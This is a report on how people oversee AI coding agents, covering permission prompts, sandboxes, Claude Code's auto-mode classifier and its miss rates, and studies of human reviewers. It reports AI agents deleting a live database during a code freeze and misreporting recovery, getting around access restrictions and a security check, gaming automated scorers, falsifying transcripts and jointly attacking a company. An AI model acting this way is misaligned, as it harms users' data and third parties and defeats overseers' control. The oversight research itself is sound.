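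A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It limits the damage from a bad action, but doesn't check whether an action is sensible. If the invoice agent works in a sandbox with made-up customers, it can delete all of them without affecting a real one. Somebody has to set the sandbox up and adjust it whenever the agent needs a new tool or connection. The agent can also do unwanted things inside it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

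A classifier is a model that judges each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It can take the user's request into account, which a fixed list can't, but it sometimes makes mistakes. The last option is to have no prompts or checks. This is the fastest, but it leaves any protection to backups and sandboxes.

Developers often combine these methods. Codex can work freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval to go beyond it. GitHub's coding agent can save changes to its own branch, a separate version of the code, but can't send them directly to the project's main version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that forbids an action still applies when the user has turned off approval prompts, according to the company's *permission modes*.

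### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, a Claude Code setting that uses a classifier. Until then, users mainly chose between approving actions themselves, setting up a sandbox and turning off approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts and that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue.

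The 93% acceptance rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and two users each refuse 70. Both have accepted 93%, but the first refused all ten harmful requests, while the second refused at random and would stop fewer than one on average.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has chosen to allow. These run without a check, but auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without a check, because the user can review them later with version control, software that records each change to the code. The third tier covers everything else, including most shell commands, web requests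 and changes to files outside the project. The classifier judges these actions.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through it before deciding. Both stages assess what the action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion was hard to reverse.

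The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore can't check some of the agent's choices. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier can't see the list.

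When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve a person.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and invented attempts to leak data.

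| Classifier | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At these rates, if an agent sent the classifier 300 harmless actions in a day, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 26 of them, while both stages together would block only about one. In return, the full classifier missed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

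A sample of 52 is too small to measure the miss rate precisely. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, nine misses would be consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. But each was a case that an employee had refused or that someone or something had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any harmful actions that went unnoticed. Anthropic also tested its own product, using data from its own staff. The 17% may also be out of date, because the classifier now runs on a newer model by default.

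The number of harmful actions that get through also depends on how often agents attempt them. If one action in 1,000 is an overreach and each developer's agent sends the classifier 300 actions a day, a 17% miss rate would let through about one overreach per developer every 20 working days. A team of ten developers would have about one every two working days.

Anthropic didn't have people judge the same 52 actions, so the test can't show whether the classifier is better than a careful reviewer or a tired one. The company called auto mode a large improvement on having no prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

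### A comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic later compared the classifier with people, though on a different set of commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

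The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than the classifier stopped alone, so adding a reviewer who pays this little attention would add almost no protection.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They caught about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but even early in a session they caught only about 17%. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but none of their own work was at risk. An engineer protecting her company's customer database might be much more careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

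The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas a real overreach can look like a reasonable way to finish the task, so the 89% also doesn't show an improvement on the earlier result, in which the classifier caught 83% of overreaching actions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different kinds of work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common serious harm is overall.

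Outside tests partly check these claims, though Anthropic commissioned or reported several of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate stress test by Ji and others, which used deliberately ambiguous user instructions, auto mode missed some actions that went too far.

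Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans in August 2026. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. People may reject a plan just to improve it, so the two figures don't directly compare how carefully people review prompts and plans. Still, people don't seem to approve everything an agent shows them, and a plan may give them more to judge than a single command.

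### How people answer prompts

Independent studies also find that many people approve actions without reading them closely. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of the people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people may have overstated how much they read.

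Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code and reviewing actions catch different problems. For example, if the invoice agent copies the customer database to a public website, the pull request may not show it.

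Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. Some of them may have been working in sandboxes where close review wasn't necessary, but the survey can't show how many.

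If people don't read prompts, they could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user. The third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

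| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model, which referred some actions to the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user's own rules, with prompts for "ask" | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was working. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically.

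The second group's result is relevant to auto mode. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. They had far fewer prompts than the first group but were no stricter. A classifier that refers doubtful cases to a person may therefore give less protection than one that blocks them and makes the agent find another way.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't asked for but might have welcomed. A third of the first group let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to defend. But nothing in the simulation was real, and people might protect their own files better. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the results were similar without them.

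### Reversibility and reach

The rule for deciding when a question is worth asking also applies to permission prompts. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the developer catches 90% of the harmful ones. The prompt is worth her time if a harmful action would set her back more than about three hours. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would have to set her back more than 20 hours. Prompts are therefore best kept for actions that could do a lot of damage.

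The damage an action can do depends mainly on whether someone can reverse it and how far its effects reach. Anthropic used both factors to grade the harm in real sessions. A reversible change inside the agent's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and permanent harm to a whole company scored 10. Designers could sort the invoice agent's actions the same way.

| Action | Can it be reversed? | Who could be affected? | Suitable control |
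|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the date function in a separate copy of the code | Yes | Nobody else yet | Run without asking |
| Delete the developer's only copy of her notes | No | The developer | Make a backup first, or ask |
| Restart a test server that several teams use | Yes | Colleagues | Check automatically |
| Rewrite invoices in the live database | Only with a good backup | Customers | Ask a person |
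| Email corrected invoices to customers | No | Customers | Ask a person |

The type of command is a less reliable guide. Deleting a file is harmless if version control has a copy. Reading a file changes nothing, and in Salerno and colleagues' study, 98% of respondents were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds. But if the file contains a password and the agent sends it to an outside service, nobody can undo the leak.

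An action's reach can also change. The edit to the date function affects only the agent's copy until somebody merges it and puts it into use. After that, it could also change the payroll. A person can check the edit at that point instead of approving every edit.

These few prompts would also have to be easier to judge. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether the action can be undone and how. Before the agent writes to the live database, for example, the prompt could show that the command will change 212 unsent invoices and none of the 4,000 sent ones, and that a backup from five minutes ago is available. The developer would notice at once if the number of invoices to be changed were 4,212. The software would have to calculate these figures itself, because the agent's description could be wrong.

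### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells online programming tools. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could.

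The code freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the software enforced it. Yan describes a similar case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

A compulsory prompt would have let Lemkin refuse, and he probably would have if it had included a warning that the command would erase live data. If it had shown only a technical command after dozens of routine ones, he might have approved it. An allow-list would have helped only if it left out commands that change the database. A classifier might have blocked the deletion, since his instruction to change nothing was clear, but classifiers sometimes miss such actions.

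The most reliable protection would have been to give the agent a separate copy of the database and no password for the live one. The same mistake would then have destroyed only test data, whether or not anyone was paying attention. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing an automatic separation between development and live databases.

Separation doesn't remove the need for approval altogether, because somebody still has to apply the finished changes to the live database. But that is one decision about work the developer has already tested, and she can make a backup first.

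### Confirming first or undoing later

Lemkin's data survived because he could restore it. If people can reliably undo an agent's actions, the agent can make many mistakes without doing lasting harm, and nobody has to approve each action in advance.

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, one of which is a mistake. Confirming each action takes ten seconds, or 50 minutes a day. If noticing and reversing the mistake takes 20 minutes, relying on undo takes less time, even if the developer would have caught every mistake beforehand.

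Now suppose that undo fails one time in ten, and that the developer loses ten hours when it does. She then loses 80 minutes to the average mistake. If she confirms every action and catches 90% of mistakes, she loses 58 minutes a day, so confirmation is better. If she catches only 13.6%, she loses 119 minutes a day, and relying on undo is better. An unreliable undo is therefore a good reason to ask for confirmation only if the person confirming checks actions carefully.

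Undo works only if somebody notices the mistake while a good backup still exists, and the agent must not be able to delete that backup. Restoring it can also destroy good work. If the agent damages the invoices at nine and the developer finds out at five, going back to last night's copy would erase the day's orders. She would need a record of each change to reverse only the bad ones.

Some effects can't be undone because they have left the company's systems. The developer can restore an invoice in the database, but can't unsend the email that went with it. Yan suggests that an agent could announce a reversible action and start a short countdown, during which the user can cancel it. The agent could similarly hold emails in an outbox for ten minutes before sending them. This takes less effort than approving each email, but it protects customers only if someone checks the outbox in time.

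## Watching and interrupting an agent at work

Once the developer has approved the plan and allowed routine actions, she steps in only when something looks wrong. This is called supervision by exception, or being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop."

The interface typically shows the plan, the current step and a running list of actions. If the person supervising sees a problem, she can pause the agent, give it new instructions, or do the step herself. This lets her glance at the screen a few times instead of approving hundreds of actions, but she can stop a mistake only if she looks at the right moment.

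### What the supervisor has to know in time

Suppose the developer checks on the agent briefly every ten minutes. If it spends an hour rewriting the wrong file, she will notice after about five minutes on average. If it runs a two-minute command that damages the customer database, the chance that she looks while the command is running is one in five, and she would still have to understand what she saw and stop the command before it finished. Live supervision is therefore better at catching slow failures, such as an agent repeating the same steps, than quick ones. Quick and permanent damage calls for a safeguard that acts beforehand, such as a permission prompt or a sandbox.

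In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. They argue that the builders of the agents they observed put most effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

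The payroll problem involves all four. To prevent it, the developer has to see that the agent is editing the date function, know that payroll uses the same function, and be able to stop the run before anyone puts the change into use. She also has to know what stopping will leave behind. If she halts the agent when it has corrected 100 of 212 unsent invoices, the database will contain both right and wrong dates until somebody finishes the corrections or reverses them.

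A full activity log may not help with any of this. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two cities, of all the US cities where presidents were born, are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it in order to check the names of two cities. If the agents were still working, they would be well past the steps in the log by the time she finished.

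The log may also leave out the reason for a decision, and the agent's own explanation can be incomplete or wrong. Passi and Singh recommend that builders show a few cues that reveal a failure while the person can still act on it. For the invoice agent, a single line stating that payroll also uses this function would be more useful than a complete transcript. But designers have to choose the cues in advance, and they would think to display that line only if they already suspected that shared functions were a risk.

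### Lessons from a fruit-fly laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing whether agents could carry out ordinary analyses in a way scientists would accept. They use cases from this work to explain three kinds of oversight: auditing a run afterwards, monitoring it while it happens, and steering. They use "steering" to mean configuring and guiding an agent before it starts, though many people use the word for redirecting an agent in the middle of a task.

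In the auditing case, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The task was to calculate averages for every fly and then average across the group. The agent produced a file with figures close enough to the right answer to pass the laboratory's test, but when the team reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all of them.

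The agent's answer was close only because the one fly it looked at happened to be typical. If three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second, the average is 5, and an agent that looked only at the second fly would also report 5. With a different fly or a different video, the shortcut could give a badly wrong result, and nobody could tell from the output that the agent had used it.

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "swing", when the leg is in the air, or "stance", when it is on the ground. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, could monitor this work more quickly, without reading the agent's code, by glancing at a simple plot of the left and right front legs' positions. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something has gone wrong before the labelling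 starts.

The same plot would miss a subtler mistake. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the program runs without errors, but the labels describe the wrong moments. Somebody would have to compare a few labels with the video to catch this. A cue is useful for the failures it was designed to reveal, so a supervisor who relies on one plot could be confident about a result that is slightly wrong throughout.

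The steering case was an argument about how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that the longer version would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost less to run. The invoice developer isn't testing her agent, so she needn't worry about helping it too much, but she has to decide how much time to spend writing instructions.

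The laboratory team ran its agents on prepared tasks and examined the results and logs afterwards, without watching the agents continuously. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence about what a supervisor would need to see, but weak evidence about how often people watching live would catch such mistakes.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Its basic unit of analysis was the turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

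The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it reflects growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as well as better models.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
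|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also stopped it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, and advises policymakers not to require people to approve every action.

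The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, as classified by Anthropic's own model, Claude, was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%). These stops help with supervision because they don't depend on the user watching, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

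### Whether experienced users are really watching

A shift from approving to interrupting could explain the figures by itself only if users interrupted far more often with auto-approve on than with it off. The overall rate rises from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approve goes from 20% to 40% of sessions. If the rates with and without auto-approve each stayed fixed, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve and only 1% without it. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also differ from new ones in some other way.

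Experienced users may interrupt more often than new users simply because they are different people. Suppose 20 of 100 new users are professionals who interrupt 9% of turns, and the other 80 interrupt 4%. The average is 5%. If only the professionals keep using the tool, the average among experienced users will be 9%, although nobody has changed their habits. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had therefore averaged about five a day, and is unlikely to resemble the typical new user.

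Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People interrupted more often on complex tasks, so the interruption rate could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Harder tasks may also produce longer turns, which give users more time to interrupt.

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they pay less attention and have more mistakes to repair. Suppose the developer used to refuse a bad command at the prompt. With auto-approve on, the command runs, and she interrupts a minute later when she notices the consequences. This adds an interruption, even though she caught the mistake later than she would have at the prompt.

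In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, which fits both active monitoring and late repair. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch, and it doesn't show how many they miss.

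Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic sees both this fall and the rise in interventions among more experienced customers as encouraging. Both readings are plausible, since a better agent needs less help and a more alert user intervenes more often. The number of interventions therefore can't show by itself whether oversight is getting better or worse.

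In data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier that produced them sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Some decline is natural, because approving each step is harder on a long task, but people may be supervising least where mistakes are hardest to find.

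A better test would follow the same people over time, on similar tasks, and record how soon they stopped the agent after each mistake. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but that averages fewer than two sessions per person, too few to trace how most individuals change. The February figures show that experienced users still step in, but not that they watch closely. With a median turn of 45 seconds, many may interrupt just because they are at the screen waiting for the agent to finish, which wouldn't carry over to a run that lasts all afternoon.

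### What developers do instead of watching

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely monitored agents during a run. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One had learned that after half an hour to an hour, an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for.

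This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's figures, because a developer who ignores the agent until it takes too long will still interrupt some turns. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect their participants didn't watch because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check afterwards. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

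Spotting a problem didn't always help, because redirecting an agent could fail. Two participants found mid-run corrections inefficient or unreliable, and one preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting makes more sense when it throws away less work. Suppose the invoice agent has been running for 20 minutes, and it takes five minutes to find out whether a correction has worked. Trying the correction first saves time on average if it works more than one time in four. If the software saves a copy of the work every five minutes, she can restart from a copy made shortly before the mistake and lose much less work.

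Developers who don't watch the run have to judge it from what is left at the end. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used for this:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the summaries and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

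Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to read. Relying on a plan is riskier than relying on tests, because tests at least examine the code, whereas a plan describes what the agent intended before it started. But tests can also miss problems. The fruit-fly analysis passed its test despite skipping a step that any sensible plan would have included. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the hardest shortcut to defend, because the developer is least able to notice mistakes there. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

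Another participant gave two agents the same prompt and trusted their answers more when they matched. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes. If both misread "fix the invoice dates" in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what people catch when they watch an agent work. They built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that tricks or pressures people into a choice they might not otherwise make. One site had a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Another made registration look compulsory when it wasn't.

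Each of 22 participants did eight of 16 tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause. Letting a recording play signaled approval, and skipping ahead signaled disagreement. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

In ten of the 16 tasks, people avoided the trap more often when overseeing the agent, and in two they avoided it less often. In the other four, everyone avoided it whether or not they were overseeing the agent. The paper's text reports improvements in 14 tasks, which is true only if those four ties count as improvements.

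The agent deserves some of the credit. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator by itself avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The next table shows the average published results for each of these two groups of tasks.

| Tasks | People working alone avoided the trap | People overseeing Operator avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 traps Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
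| The 5 where it stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

In the first group of tasks, people mostly had to let a good run continue. The second group tested their judgement better, and people still fell for almost half the traps. They did better than people working alone, perhaps because a pause drew attention to a choice they would otherwise have clicked past. But only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so a difference in any single task could be due to chance.

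Tang and colleagues found that participants often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't recognised. This caution worked well in a study where participants lost nothing by abandoning a task, but the invoice developer would have to restart the work after each stop.

Watching the agent also narrowed what people saw. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, or at the one tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Overseers reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone, though the difference could also be because the agent avoided some of the traps.

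The display made supervision harder. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Wondering whether the agent picked the cheapest rubbish bags, for example, takes attention away from the small print. Participants watched recordings, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have redirected the agent successfully.

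### Runs that last for hours

All these participants supervised one short task at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company's staff used an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model kept trying when earlier ones would have stopped and returned to the user, and some of what it tried was unwanted. OpenAI paused access to it, changed the model and its safeguards, and later restored limited access.

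In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results to an open website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and published its results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea and used it.

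Someone who checks every ten minutes has six chances to step in over an hour. Whether those checks would have helped depends on what the display showed. "Working on submission" would have looked harmless, but a warning that the agent was trying to reach an outside website would have looked suspicious.

In another case, each of the model's steps could look acceptable, but together they got around a security check. The model had been open about this in its comments to the user and in its recorded reasoning, so anyone reading these at the time could have seen it. But it is hard for a person to keep reading when a run lasts for hours or days. OpenAI also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the user might need to repeat a limit set at the beginning.

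OpenAI's response included an automatic monitor that follows the whole run, whereas the permission classifiers described earlier mostly judge one action at a time. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether to continue. The user no longer has to watch for hours.

That decision gets harder if most alerts are false. Suppose one session in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and the monitor catches 90% of those sessions but also pauses 2% of harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, it would raise nine real alerts and about 200 false ones. A user who has resumed twenty harmless sessions in a row may resume the next one without checking it. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

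OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which did no harm only because it timed out. The company reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. However, OpenAI is reporting on its own system, and several weeks of limited use is a short trial.

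### More than a thousand agents at once

OpenAI's monitor looks at one whole run at a time, but some problems are visible only across many runs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills in environments that were supposed to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

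Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of that effort. A person supervising a single agent might have realised that its task couldn't be done and cancelled it, but the test had launched tens of thousands of agents.

One person could not have read the agents' messages and files as they were sent. The agents sent an average of nine or ten a minute, day and night, and a person who needed ten seconds for each could read only six. Reading all of them afterwards at that pace would have taken about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Reading only a few agents' records would have been quicker but could have missed how the work fitted together, because one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and those agents often passed parts of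 the work on.

The agents began using their main message board on the evening of 8 July and launched the attack on 11 July, which left more than two days to intervene. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so a supervisor could have known something was wrong from the existence of the messages, without reading them. A simple count could have raised the alarm within hours if somebody had thought to monitor the channel the agents were using.

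METR's investigators were also short of reading time. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credit and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable", so their figures are estimates. The investigation didn't cover how OpenAI discovered the incident or responded to it, so it doesn't show what the company's staff could see at the time.

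The records weren't entirely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. To support this work and live supervision, the software would have to keep its records where the agents can't change them.

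## Using machines to help people check finished work

METR's investigators had AI agents do part of their reading because they couldn't read it all themselves. The invoice developer can do the same with a finished pull request, and she has several other ways to review more efficiently. All of these methods save time by letting her skip something, so each requires her to trust something she hasn't checked.

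| Method | What she no longer checks | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | The whole job at once | That the parts work together |
| Tests | Behaviour that the tests cover | That the tests are right and cover the cases that matter |
| Formal proof | Whether the code ever breaks a stated rule | That the rule is the right one |
| AI reviewer | Code about which the AI raises no concern | That the AI detects serious faults |
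| Summary tied to evidence | Most of the code and the activity log | That the evidence is genuine and nothing important is missing |
| Ranking by risk | Work with a low risk score | That the score reflects the real risk |
| Random sampling | Everything outside the sample | That she can live with the faults in the unread work |

### One pull request from start to finish

Suppose the agent's pull request changes 30 files. The developer asks the agent to split it and finds that only two files contain the new date function and its tests. The other 28 just switch to the function's new name. She can now read the two difficult files closely and skim the rest, though the total amount of code is the same. Some faults appear only when the parts are combined, so the team should also test the combined version.

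The tests run first because they take almost none of her time. One fails because an invoice issued on the night the clocks change in Sydney gets the wrong date. The agent corrects the code and the tests pass.

The agent could also try to prove that the function is correct. A formal proof could cover every moment and every time zone, but somebody would still have to state the right rule. If the tax rules required London dates, a proof about Sydney dates would be valid but useless to the company. For most business software, stating the complete rule precisely would take longer than reviewing the code.

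Next, an AI reviewer reads the request, the changed files and the code around them, and leaves three comments. It suggests a clearer name for a variable, warns that the function will fail for customers with no time zone on record, and points out that payroll uses the same function.

The developer ignores the suggestion about the name. She looks at the database and finds that every customer must have a time zone, so the time zone warning is wrong. Then she opens the payroll code and confirms that the new function would change the dates on payslips. She decides that payslips should keep London dates and asks the agent to give payroll its own function. The agent does this, the tests pass again, and she merges the change.

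The AI reviewer found a problem she might have missed, but it also raised a false alarm that took up a few minutes. She still had to decide what payslips should show. Nobody checked whether Australian invoices should carry the local date at all, because the agent's work, the tests and the AI review were all based on her request, which said they should.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

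METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often people reject code that has passed its tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed fixes that five AI models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were about a third to a half of their test pass rates.

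Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests might have caught the first kind of fault, but tests rarely measure whether the next developer can follow the code.

The study doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after feedback, and newer models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the project's usual automatic checks. But they ignored the lack of proper tests for the fixes, and this made the AI's work look better.

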